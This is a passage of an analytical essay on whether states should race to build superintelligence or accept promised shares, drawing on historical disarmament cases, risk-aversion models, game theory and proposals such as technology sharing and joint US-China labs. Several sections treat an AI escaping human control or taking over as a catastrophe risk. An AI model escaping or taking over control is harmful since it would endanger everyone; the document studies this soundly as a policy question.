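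Japan kept negotiating. *The 7th Imperial Conference*, from JACAR, the Japanese government's archive of historical records, sets out the terms that the leadership approved on 5 November. Japan would withdraw most of its troops from China within two years of a peace treaty but keep some in the north, in part of Mongolia and on the island of Hainan for about 25 years. The American reply of 26 November called for complete withdrawal from China and Indochina and offered to restore trade. In *Testimony by Prime Minister Tojo*, Hideki Tojo, Konoe's successor, told the postwar tribunal in Tokyo that Japan's leaders were "dumbfounded at the severity" of the reply.

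Japan's leaders treated lasting decline as roughly equal to losing a war, but losing the war was far worse. If Japan had accepted restraint on American terms, it would have lost its conquests in China and its army would have been humiliated. If Washington had then broken its word and kept the embargo, Japan would have had a navy short of fuel and a weak position in every later negotiation. But it would still have governed itself, since the United States had no plan to occupy a Japan that stayed at peace. The war Japan fought instead killed about three million Japanese, destroyed most of its large cities, and ended with the loss of Korea and Taiwan and foreign occupation until 1952.

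Some people saw the mistake beforehand. On 29 November the government consulted Japan's senior statesmen at the palace, as Tojo also testified. One of them, the former prime minister Mitsumasa Yonai, warned against losing everything at once while trying to avoid losing it little by little.

Japan's leaders were also wrong about their chance of winning. The historian Jeffrey Record concluded in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009) that they underestimated how united and determined Americans would be once attacked. He also blamed the United States for underestimating Japanese fear and honour and for expecting too much of sanctions. Personal danger probably influenced Japan's leaders too. Officers had assassinated several politicians in the 1930s, and a leader who ordered a retreat from China had reason to fear the same. Caution alone therefore doesn't explain Japan's decision.

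The occupation was milder than many Japanese expected, and the country later prospered. That makes D less terrible in hindsight, but it doesn't strengthen the case for war, because Japan could have accepted the American terms without first losing three million people.

### States that gave up nuclear weapons

Japan shows what can go wrong when a state refuses restraint, and Ukraine is the usual example of the opposite mistake. Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal when the Soviet Union broke up, and in 1994 it agreed to give the weapons up. According to Snopes' *Did Ukraine Give Up Its Nuclear Power Through the Budapest Memorandum?* (2022), it asked in return for compensation for the uranium in the warheads, help with the cost of destroying its missiles, and security assurances. Russia agreed to provide the compensation and the United States agreed to help with the missiles,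 and both largely delivered within a few years.

Ukraine's assurances were weaker. In the *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994), Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirmed that they would respect Ukraine's borders and refrain from using force against it. If Ukraine faced aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used", they had to seek help from the UN Security Council, where Russia had a veto. Otherwise, they had only to consult. Euromaidan Press' *The Budapest Memorandum* (2014) calls the undertakings "little more than the reiteration" of what the three had already promised everyone. Russia had already broken the memorandum by annexing Crimea when Ukraine registered it with the United Nations in October 2014. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

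The harm done by this broken promise is clear, but it is harder to judge whether Ukraine would have done better by trying to keep the weapons. The warheads were on Ukrainian territory, while Moscow controlled the launch codes. The historian Mariana Budjeryn stresses in *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) that a usable deterrent would have taken time and money Ukraine hardly had. Trying to build one could have brought sanctions and isolation, and perhaps a Russian attack while the country had few friends. But the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine needed a deterrent against the kind of Russian aggression that followed. Ukraine made a mistake if it had a good chance of building one, but if the attempt would probably have failed, restraint gave it nearly twenty years of independence and the time to build up the army and foreign support with which it later resisted.

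Blinken OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum* reports that Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up their Soviet weapons at the same time and received the same assurances in separate documents. Russia has invaded neither, but Belarus has become heavily dependent on Moscow and now hosts Russian nuclear weapons, while Kazakhstan has kept much more freedom. Since the wording was the same, the difference must lie in what Russia wanted from each country and what it expected to get away with. A rival's interests are therefore better evidence for estimating q than the text of its promise.

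Libya announced in December 2003 that it would end its programmes for weapons of mass destruction and admit inspectors. Its rewards included, according to 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011), a 10-billion-dollar deal with France and two meetings between Muammar Gaddafi and President Sarkozy in 2007. In March 2011, after Gaddafi tried to crush an uprising, Western countries intervened from the air. French jets were the first to bomb his forces, and rebels killed him that October.

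North Korea concluded that Gaddafi's mistake was to disarm. Its foreign ministry called the deal "an invasion tactic to disarm the country" (PRI, 2011). But keeping the programme would not have given Gaddafi a weapon for years, if ever. It would have kept Libya under sanctions, and the invasion of Iraq had just shown how the United States might treat a government it suspected of hiding such weapons. The broken promise ended as badly for Gaddafi as anything could have, but it came after more than seven years in power with better foreign relations and more trade. His case supports the claim that B equals D only if one ignores those years and counts only the ruler's fate.

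In March 2026, during the American war with Iran, Kim Jong Un again defended North Korea's decision to keep its nuclear weapons. Without naming Iran, he said "the present situation clearly proves" that the decision was right, according to Ripley's *Kim Jong Un uses Iran war to justify North Korea's decision*. Having a weapon probably does protect North Korea. But Iran had a nuclear programme and no weapon, and President Trump had justified attacking it by saying that it posed an "imminent" threat. Iran's position was closer to that of a racer still trying to catch up, and it illustrates how a visible attempt to do so can make losing worse.

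South Africa is the clearest case of disarmament without harm. It built six nuclear weapons in secret, dismantled them around 1990, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed in 1993 what it had done. Nobody attacked it, but its government was not relying on a rival's promise. Disarming was safe because hardly anyone had a reason to exploit it. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the threat that had led South Africa to build the weapons was disappearing.

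Ukraine and Libya come up more often than South Africa because broken promises are more memorable than kept ones. Counting only the famous failures makes restraint look much more dangerous than it has been. Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina and Brazil all gave up work on nuclear weapons, and no one has invaded any of them because of it.

Counting every case has the opposite bias, because states choose whether to disarm. South Korea and Taiwan had American protection, and Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear programs together and inspected each other's facilities. States with more dangerous enemies, such as Israel and Pakistan, kept their weapons, so nobody knows what would have happened to them without them. Only four countries have given up finished nuclear weapons on their soil, and Russia invaded one of them. Four cases are too few to show how large either bias is,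 and none of the four countries faced a rival that might soon become too strong for anyone to resist.

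## A rival who may race and a catastrophe that may strike both

The argument from having nothing to lose assumes that racing cannot end in anything worse than subordination. Many AI researchers doubt that. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 of them, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. Losing control of an AI far more capable than people could ruin the winner of the race along with everyone else. This outcome, catastrophe (C), is worse than subordination. Whether caution then favours racing or restraint depends partly on who can cause the catastrophe.

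### If only one's own racing can cause a catastrophe

If the rival is not trying to build such an AI and will not start, a catastrophe can happen only if the party itself races. An American government might be in roughly this position if Rendall and colleagues are right that Beijing shows little public sign of racing to superintelligence.

Of the earlier examples, restraint looked worst in the one where a broken promise left 0.1 units and losing the race left 1. The table keeps those figures, with even odds of winning, and adds a 1% chance that racing ends in a catastrophe that leaves 0.01 units.

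| Relative risk aversion (γ) | Required trust with no risk of catastrophe | Required trust with a 1% risk if one races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 66% | 65% |
| 2 | 95% | 85% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 0% |

A party with γ = 3, which previously refused almost any promise, now abstains even if it is sure that the rival will cheat. It would rather have 0.1 units for certain than race with a 1% chance of ending up with 0.01. The worst outcome of racing is now lower than the worst outcome of abstaining, so a sufficiently cautious party returns to restraint. If the catastrophe risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, this happens at about γ = 4.

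These results depend heavily on the 0.01. If a catastrophe left nothing at all, power utility with γ of 1 or more would give it a utility of minus infinity, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would be enough to rule out racing. Hardly anyone would accept that. Writing about climate change in *A small chance of disaster*, Broome (2013) accepts that a small chance of disaster may be the most important consideration in a decision, but argues that whether it is depends on a moral judgement about how bad the disaster would be.

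### If the rival races regardless

If the rival is racing anyway, its AI may escape control even if the other party abstains. Catastrophe is then the worst outcome whether that party races or abstains, and only its probability differs.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give an example in which the United States is close to building superintelligence and is 90% sure it can control it. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance China will build superintelligence, which would end in either a loss of control or Chinese dominance. A state that cares above all about its own survival treats these two outcomes as equally bad. Racing then has a 10% chance of the worst case, compared with 20% for restraint, so the United States races even though its project might end humanity.

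Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, does not favour either racing or restraint here, because both have the same worst case. One way to break the tie is to ignore the shared catastrophe and compare the next-worst outcomes, which are a lost race (D) for racing and a broken promise (B) for restraint. If B equals D, the next comparison is between the best outcomes, and it favours racing because winning beats a share.

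The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed another rule in 1951, for decisions in which the evidence is too thin to support any probabilities. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that the decision-maker scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, then picks the option with the highest score. If racing and restraint have equally bad worst outcomes, the party races unless it puts no weight on the best case, because racing has the better best outcome. Neither rule seems suitable for this choice, because both leave out how likely a catastrophe is, and that likelihood may be the only thing about the catastrophe that the party can still change.

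Expected utility does take the risk of catastrophe into account. Suppose a catastrophe leaves 0.01 units, a broken promise is as bad as a lost race, and the odds of winning are even. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the rival races alone and 30% if both race, because they would hurry. The required trust at γ = 1 is then 28%, compared with 55% when there was no risk of catastrophe. At γ = 2 it is zero.

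Suppose instead that the party thinks it is the more careful developer. Its own AI would have a 10% chance of escaping control and its rival's a 20% chance, and racing raises neither figure. With even odds of winning, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and restraint a 20% risk. At γ = 1 the party needs 66% trust in the promise. At γ = 2 even a guaranteed share is not enough, because restraint adds five percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. A very cautious party should choose whichever option makes a catastrophe less likely.

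Aschenbrenner relied on a version of this when he argued that a healthy American lead would let the United States slow down and get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed Washington would treat safety as an important goal, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for it.

Katzke and Futerman give more general reasons to expect racing to increase the danger. They start from the racers' own premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, AI would have to improve too quickly for rivals to catch up or intervene, which would also leave very little time to develop ways of controlling it. Competition would pull money and researchers away from that work. A nuclear-armed rival who accepted the premise would also have a reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A government could avoid the danger of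 war only if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals had not noticed what was at stake or thought they could win themselves. But if the rivals think they can win, the race is probably close, and nobody has a lead that would give them time for safety work.

This argument is convincing against a government that expects a close race. It is weaker against a government that already has a long lead over a careless rival, because restraint would leave the most dangerous stage of development to that rival.

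### Kavka's rule for choosing between disasters

In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka examined a similar choice about nuclear weapons. The United States could keep its weapons and accept a smaller risk of nuclear war, or give them up and accept a greater risk of Soviet domination, a less severe disaster.

Kavka thought neither expected utility nor maximin could plausibly settle the matter. Expected utility needs reliable numbers, which nobody had. Maximin would require a government to accept almost certain domination to remove even a remote chance of war.

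Kavka proposed the disaster avoidance principle instead. It applies when every option risks a disaster and the decision-maker can tell which disaster is worse and which is more likely, but not by how much. She should choose the option with the lowest chance of any disaster. Since Kavka judged nuclear war under deterrence to be less likely than Soviet domination after disarmament, he concluded that deterrence was permissible, even for a utilitarian. His *Moral paradoxes of nuclear deterrence* (1987) argues that a great deal can be at stake even if nobody can calculate reliable expected utilities, as long as the differences in utility are extremely large.

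The philosopher Douglas Lackey did attempt a calculation. By his figures, a utilitarian could justify deterrence only if it made nuclear war about fifteen times less likely than unilateral disarmament would, and he did not believe it did. Kavka responded in 1983 with doubts about unilateral disarmament, and Lackey replied to him and to the political scientist Russell Hardin in *Disarmament Revisited* (1983). Kavka's best defence is probably that Lackey's conclusion can be no more reliable than the probabilities behind it. But Kavka's own principle partly shares this problem, because someone still has to judge which disaster is more likely.

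Robert Goodin distrusted probabilities even more than Kavka did. In *Nuclear Disarmament as a Moral Certainty* (1985), he argued that a government should prefer the policy that rules out an all-out nuclear exchange, rather than gamble on the odds of one. Kavka's objection to maximin also applies to Goodin's approach, which could require a country to accept a very high risk of domination. Disarming also would not make nuclear war impossible, because a disarmed country might rearm in a crisis.

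McMahan (1986) defended the rule that one policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad outcome more likely. The rule applies when the increase in probability is not significantly greater than the decrease and the policy has no other serious drawbacks. McMahan used it to argue for American nuclear disarmament combined with a non-nuclear defence.

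The two rules can conflict in an AI race. Suppose again that the rival is racing, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the party abstains and 30% if it races, and that the odds of winning are even. Racing then ends in disaster 65% of the time (30% catastrophe and 35% subordination). If the rival is 35% likely to pay the promised share, restraint ends in disaster 68.5% of the time (10% catastrophe and 58.5% subordination). Under Kavka's principle the party should race. Under McMahan's rule it should probably abstain, because abstaining cuts the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points and raises the risk of subordination by only slightly more. If the rival is at least 39% likely to pay, the party should abstain under Kavka's principle too.

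A country that kept its nuclear weapons could expect to remain independent unless war broke out, but a country that enters an even AI race may lose and be subordinated anyway. Kavka's defence of deterrence is therefore a poor precedent for racing unless the racer is a strong favourite. His principle is also hard to accept when one disaster is far worse than the other. Someone who thinks human extinction is a thousand times worse than foreign rule has no good reason to add their probabilities as if the two disasters were equally bad.

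The philosopher Martin Peterson showed that some precise versions of the precautionary principle, another cautious rule, are inconsistent with other criteria for making decisions. Some defenders replied that his results do not cover deep uncertainty or values that cannot be compared, but Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends them to both.

### When both sides choose

In practice the rival is also deciding whether to race, and its decision may depend on what it expects the other side to do. Game theorists distinguish two situations that look similar but have very different prospects for an agreement.

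In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this with two countries deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Building costs 1, and a country that builds alone can take 2 from the other. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it gains 1 and the other loses 2. If both build, each loses 1. Whatever the other does, a country is 1 better off building, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had.

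In a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The post's example is two countries that can each retaliate against a nuclear attack. If neither strikes, both get 0. A country that strikes first suffers retaliation and gets −2. If its enemy strikes, it gets −4 by striking too, because that weakens the enemy's forces a little, and −5 by refraining. Neither country wants to strike unless it thinks the other will.

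The political scientist Robert Jervis used both games in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which asks why states that want peace still threaten each other. He argued that the main cause is the fear of being exploited. A state that could recover from being cheated can cooperate despite its doubts, but one that would be destroyed may arm even if its doubts are slight.

In 2023 Katja Grace argued in TIME that AI is not an arms race. She pointed out that individual researchers and investors may gain far more from winning than society does, and that the best move in such a trap is to leave it if possible. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, is named after the more familiar game, but Roussel and colleagues credit it with combining both views in one model.

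The 2026 post argues that the risk of catastrophe determines which game the two sides are playing. Its model has a gain W from winning, a harm L from losing to a rival that keeps control of its AI, and a harm C from catastrophe, all measured from what each side gets if neither builds. The probability of catastrophe is d if either side builds. If both build, each has an even chance of coming first.

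A government that builds alone gains W with probability 1 − d and suffers C with probability d. If it is sure its rival will not build, it prefers to hold back when d × C is greater than (1 − d) × W, that is, when d is greater than W/(W + C). If a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, the risk must exceed 50% for the government to hold back. This threshold falls to 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold the game is a stag hunt, and below it, with L equal to W as the post assumes, it is a prisoner's dilemma.

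Hunter Ash argued that deterrence would not work for AI unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". The post replies that this holds only for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be at most as bad as victory would be good. It adds that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more.

A government whose rival has stopped cannot lose the race, so the harm of losing, L, does not affect whether it should stop too and does not appear in the borderline. The post therefore concludes, correctly, that Ash's fear of losing never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. The fear may still do harm, because in a stag hunt each side has to decide whether it trusts the other enough to stop, and the harm of losing matters a great deal to that decision.

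### How much trust mutual restraint needs

A government that doubts its rival can make the mistake of holding back while the rival builds, or of building while the rival holds back.

If the rival is building, holding back costs the government its even chance of winning. That chance is worth (1 − d) × (W + L)/2, because winning instead of losing is an improvement of W + L and matters only if there is no catastrophe. If the rival is holding back, building costs the government d × C − (1 − d) × W. Restraint is the better choice if the rival is likely enough to restrain, and the lowest sufficient probability is the cost of wrongly holding back divided by the sum of the two costs:

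required chance that the rival restrains = [(1−d)(W+L)/2] / [dC + (1−d)(L−W)/2]

The table uses a 20% risk of catastrophe and a gain from winning of 1.

| Harm of losing (L) | Harm of catastrophe (C) | Required chance that the rival restrains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40% |
| 3 | 10 | 57% |
| 10 | 10 | 79% |
| 3 | 30 | 24% |

All four rows are stag hunts. In the row with the least fear of losing, a government should stop even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat. If losing is ten times as bad, it should stop only if it is almost 80% sure that the rival will stop too. This agrees with Jervis's point about exploitation. An agreement between two frightened governments may therefore fail even if both want to keep it and believe the catastrophe is real.

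The post assigns the same harm to a side that restrains and is cheated as to a side that races and loses, so it assumes that B equals D. If the harm is 3 for losing a race but 5 for being cheated, the figure in the second row rises from 57% to 73%. The figure also depends on each side's odds of winning. A laggard with a 10% chance of winning needs only a 21% chance that its rival will restrain to justify restraint, while a favourite with a 90% chance needs 71%.

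The model also assumes that two racers are no more likely to cause a catastrophe than one. If two racers hurry each other, the required chance falls. With L at 3 and C at 10, the required chance is 37% if a lone builder has a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe and two racers have a 30% risk. If two racers have a 40% risk, the government should stop even if it is certain that its rival will not, because joining the race would add more risk than its better prospects are worth. In the comments on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the post's writer makes the related point that if a loser's AI can also escape and cause a catastrophe, both sides should stop over a wider range of risks, even without trust.

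Other comments question the payoffs. One reader thinks that most people in charge of a superintelligence would produce good futures in the long run, which would make losing the race less harmful. The reader also notes that a powerful individual might expect AI to save him from ageing, so winning might be worth much more to him than to his country. For such a leader, the game could be a prisoner's dilemma even if it is a stag hunt for the people he governs.

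### What risk aversion does to a stag hunt

Risk aversion makes both losing and catastrophe seem worse relative to winning, so it increases L and C. Its overall effect depends on which grows more.

The next table uses the same units as before. Mutual restraint gives each side 1,000 units, winning a race gives 2,000, and losing a race or having an agreement broken leaves a side with 1. Each side has an even chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% whenever anyone builds. The columns differ only in how much is left after a catastrophe.

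| Relative risk aversion (γ) | Catastrophe leaves 10 units | Catastrophe leaves 1 unit | Catastrophe leaves 0.1 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | no trust is enough | no trust is enough | no trust is enough |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 89% | 79% | 70% |
| 2 | 95% | 67% | 17% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 67% | 2% |

A risk-neutral government races in every column, because it would accept a 20% risk of losing what it has for an 80% chance of doubling it. Moderate risk aversion makes the extra thousand units much less attractive and turns the game into a stag hunt, in which trusting the rival to hold back can be enough for a government to do the same.

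Beyond that point the columns diverge. If catastrophe is worse than subordination, more caution brings the required trust close to zero. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought catastrophe was worse, on the fear that the first atomic test might burn off the atmosphere. He said it was better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. If subordination is worse than catastrophe, as the slogan "Better dead than Red" implies, more caution pushes the required trust towards 100%. If the two are equally bad, the required trust settles at 67%, which is (1 − d)/(1 + d) when d is 20%.

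That middle figure rises as the risk of catastrophe falls, and is about 90% when the risk is 5%. Even a cautious government that considers foreign domination as bad as human extinction, and thinks extinction unlikely, would therefore need a great deal of confidence in its rival to hold back. Much of the disagreement about whether a careful state should race may come from how people rank these two outcomes, which more evidence about AI would not settle.

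Some evidence suggests that people condition their choices on a rival's, as players in a stag hunt should. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the opponent's last move was the best predictor of Unsafe choices, though players who began with Unsafe also tended to keep choosing it. The researchers then built a model in which successful strategies spread. When the maximum risk of a setback was 10%, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60% the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy. However, the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people behave when one side's recklessness can ruin both.

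### What the models assume about the loser

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each of two states can race or pause. Racing carries an assumed 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, while pausing carries no such risk. Without a catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the winner's advantage, which is never below 0. A catastrophe gives both states −C, and C can be greater than 1. Being destroyed is therefore always worse than being conquered in this model. For a state that saw the two as equally bad, C would be zero.

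After a pause in this model, the two states continue safely and one of them still wins. If the winner takes everything, the other is subordinated. There is no promised share, so mutual restraint protects a state from catastrophe but not from subordination.

Depending on the payoffs, the states end up in one of four "strategic worlds". In Safe Harmony, both prefer to pause regardless of what the other does. In Trust, which is a stag hunt, each prefers to pause only if the other does. In Preemption, both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

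The formulas in their appendix show how bad a catastrophe must be for each outcome. With two evenly matched states, a winner who takes everything, and the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they plot, both states race if a catastrophe's harm is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is one of trust, and above 8.9 times, both pause. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then does less to improve a racer's odds.

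Subversion requires a large gap between the two states. Suppose the leader would win 95% of the time if both did the same thing. The leader has so little to gain by racing that it pauses. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 5% to 19% by racing against a paused leader, and it does so unless a catastrophe is at least about 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. So a cautious leader may have to worry most about a rival that is far behind.

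Katzke and Futerman treat subordination and catastrophe as equally bad, because either would end a state's survival as an independent power. They still conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state therefore does better on average by holding back if its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same.

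That low figure depends on how much they think both states would gain from mutual restraint. They say their analysis still holds if states prefer it only mildly. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but it would require much more trust. If mutual restraint were worth 2.1 instead of 10, a state would need to be 91% sure that its rival would also show restraint. Their claim that cooperation is achievable therefore relies on their evidence that racing is extremely dangerous and their hope that states can check each other's compliance.

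Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, assume that losing is always less bad than disaster. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both −1, where e is the enmity between the two sides and is always below 1. They describe this assumption as an important limit on the model's scope, so the model does not apply to a government that would prefer disaster to losing.

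In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. At any point, either can use what it has or wait until it knows how to use it more safely. A state that uses the most powerful version it can build is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster.

The best-known result in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and colleagues, is that a laggard cuts corners if the two sides are very hostile and it is close enough to win that way, and otherwise waits. If a laggard that cuts corners catches up, the shared risk falls, because it can then compete using technology that it understands better. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two states are level. One reason for the difference is that Stafford and colleagues let a state wait and become safer as it learns, while Roussel and colleagues have each state choose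 only once.

Making the technology safer can also backfire. In one of their examples, where enmity is 0.3, both states always use the most powerful version if each use carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20% the laggard waits, and above 20% the leader waits as well. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% would make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would stop waiting.

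Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. People who expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage are describing such a race.

The models of Stafford and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues do not include a promise to share. If the loser believed such a promise, it would make losing less harmful and so reduce both enmity (e) and the winner's advantage. Stafford and colleagues find that lower enmity never raises the risk of disaster, and Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller winner's advantage widens the conditions under which both states pause. A promise the loser did not believe would change neither enmity nor the winner's advantage.

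## Arrangements that improve the worst case of restraint

An abstainer that doubts its rival will pay gains little from being promised a larger share. It needs an arrangement that makes payment more likely (a higher q), leaves it with more if payment never comes (a higher B), or gives it more time to notice a breach and respond. Few proposals do all three, and some improve one while worsening another.

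### What a better floor is worth

Suppose a party has even odds of winning, thinks its rival is 60% likely to pay, and would have only 0.1 units left after a breach. The other payoffs are the usual 1,000 units for the share, 2,000 for winning and 1 for losing. For each choice, the table gives the guaranteed amount that the party would value equally.

| Choice | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 45 | 2 |
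| Abstain with 60% trust and B = 0.1 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Abstain with 70% trust and B = 0.1 | 63 | 0.33 |
| Abstain with 60% trust and B = 10 | 158 | 25 |

In the starting case, the party should race at either level of caution. Raising trust by ten points changes its choice at γ = 1 but barely helps at γ = 2. Raising B to 10 units, 1% of the promised share, changes the choice at both levels. It helps as much as raising trust from 60% to 80% at γ = 1, and from 60% to 99.6% at γ = 2. This matches the earlier calculation, in which the trust required for restraint falls from 66% to 33% at γ = 1 and from 95% to zero at γ = 2.

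So a cautious government should bargain harder over what it would keep after a betrayal than over small improvements in its rival's reliability.

Besides wealth, a party that abstains could keep the ability to start racing again, which would also improve its worst case. If a cheated party could resume with the even odds it had at the start, a breach would leave it no worse off than if it had raced, and it should abstain however little it trusts its rival. In practice it would probably resume from behind, and how much it needs to trust its rival would depend on how far behind it was.

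| Chance of winning the resumed race | Required trust at γ = 1 | Required trust at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot resume, left with 1 unit | 55% | 50% |
| 10% | 49% | 44% |
| 30% | 33% | 29% |
| 45% | 11% | 9% |

Being able to re-enter the race also limits the damage from a breach. The worst outcome is then losing the resumed race, which is no worse than losing the original one, so B cannot fall below D.

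### Sharing older technology

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries with civilian nuclear power and, in return, checks that they are not building bombs. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, ask whether a similar trade could prevent a technology race. In their preliminary model, a leader and a laggard can both do research on AI. Each discovery brings some income, and any discovery might produce transformative AI, which ends the race. From then on, the winner collects a prize and the other side suffers a loss. Research also causes accidents that hurt both sides.

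Under the bargain, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader discovers something, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard gets tested technology for free, the leader no longer fears that the laggard will overtake it, and accidents become rarer because only one side is experimenting. If the leader fails to hand over a discovery or the laggard resumes research, both race from then on.

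Sharing technology with the laggard can work where paying it money fails. If the leader pays money, the laggard stands still while the leader pulls away. As the gap grows, the leader has less to fear from a renewed race, so the most it will pay to avoid one keeps falling, and at some gap it may stop paying altogether. The laggard can foresee this and would go back to racing just before that point. Expecting that, the leader would stop paying even sooner. The same reasoning works backwards to the first payment, so the two sides never make the deal. If the leader shares technology instead, the gap stays constant, and so does the leader's reason to keep its word.

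The unravelling happens when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off. When discoveries are slow, payments can continue for so long that the laggard prefers to keep collecting them. In some cases, a payment works where technology sharing does not.

The bargain also holds only when the gap between leader and laggard is the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, losing is four times as bad as winning is good. A laggard one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. At a gap of two discoveries, both sides keep the bargain. At three or more, the leader stops sharing because it no longer fears the laggard. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, the leader breaks the bargain at every gap. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation easier, because the leader has more to fear from a laggard further behind.

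This "Goldilocks" pattern appears when the everyday income from AI is neither very small nor very large. If the income is very small, a distant laggard gives up without a deal. If it is very large, both sides race regardless of the gap between them.

The bargain in *The IAEA Solution* can work with imperfect monitoring. For example, a leader that can hide its discoveries can still agree to hand over one older discovery at fixed intervals, and the laggard can see whether it arrives. For some values of the model's inputs, this is enough to sustain the bargain.

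For a government that fears subordination, however, the arrangement has a serious gap because the leader never shares the final discovery. When transformative AI arrives, the laggard suffers the harm of losing and has no threat left. Technology sharing therefore makes the promise of earlier benefits credible, but not the promise that matters most in the argument from risk aversion, a share of the winner's gains. A laggard accepts the deal because it would probably have lost anyway and does better in the meantime, but its worst case is still losing the race.

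### One laboratory for two countries

A joint laboratory would try to deal with that last discovery by making it common property. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), Goldstein and Salib note that software costs almost nothing to copy, so a leader could give its rival its best model and keep using it, and the rival would catch up at once. But a simple promise to share models isn't credible, because either country could secretly develop a better one and hand over an inferior version.

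One proposal would merge a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one. Both governments would put their AI investment into the merged laboratory so that it had the best researchers and the largest stock of chips. It would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The two countries would also split inference compute, the chips that run finished models, roughly equally, because having the best model is of little use to a country with 10,000 times fewer chips to run it on.

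If the shared laboratory stays ahead of everyone else, neither country can be hiding a better model. Each receives its share whenever the laboratory finishes a model, so neither has to wait for a victor to hand it over. If one country walks out, the other still has the latest model and half the chips. It could then resume the race at roughly even odds, and a country that can resume at even odds needs no trust in the other to choose restraint.

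An equally divided joint project offers the strongest protection of any of these proposals, but that protection depends on where the data centres are. If most of them are in one country, its government could seize them, so an equal division on paper would mean much less. The protection also depends on neither country running a secret project that overtakes the joint one, and the partners would be the two countries best able to do so. Goldstein and Salib welcome leaks between the two sides' researchers because leaks keep the rivals level, but a government could also call its own engineers home with all of the laboratory's knowledge.

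Under the proposal, each of the two governments would have to finance its main rival's access to its own most important technology, which is hard to reconcile with Washington's new chip restrictions.

### Locks, deposits and shields

The proposals that Patell and Guest call speculative would leave the countries as rivals but try to make the winner unable to dominate the others. They respond to the power-shift problem, since a winner that has become vastly richer can withstand almost any penalty but can't use a weapon that won't fire.

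A foreclosure guarantee could take two forms. Developers could build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing decisive weapons or conducting devastating cyberattacks. Or they could build systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them for conquest, even when their own government asks.

Such a guarantee would raise B without affecting payment, and a party with γ = 2 would need no trust at all if it were certain to be left with 10 units. But the guarantee may itself fail. If failure would leave 0.1 units, a party that expects no payment should abstain only if the guarantee is at least 96% reliable. For a party that thinks payment is 60% likely, the threshold falls to about 88%. A lock that the rival can't inspect is therefore worth little more than a promise. A lock's advantage must come from engineers being able to examine it in advance, since nobody can examine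 a future government's intentions.

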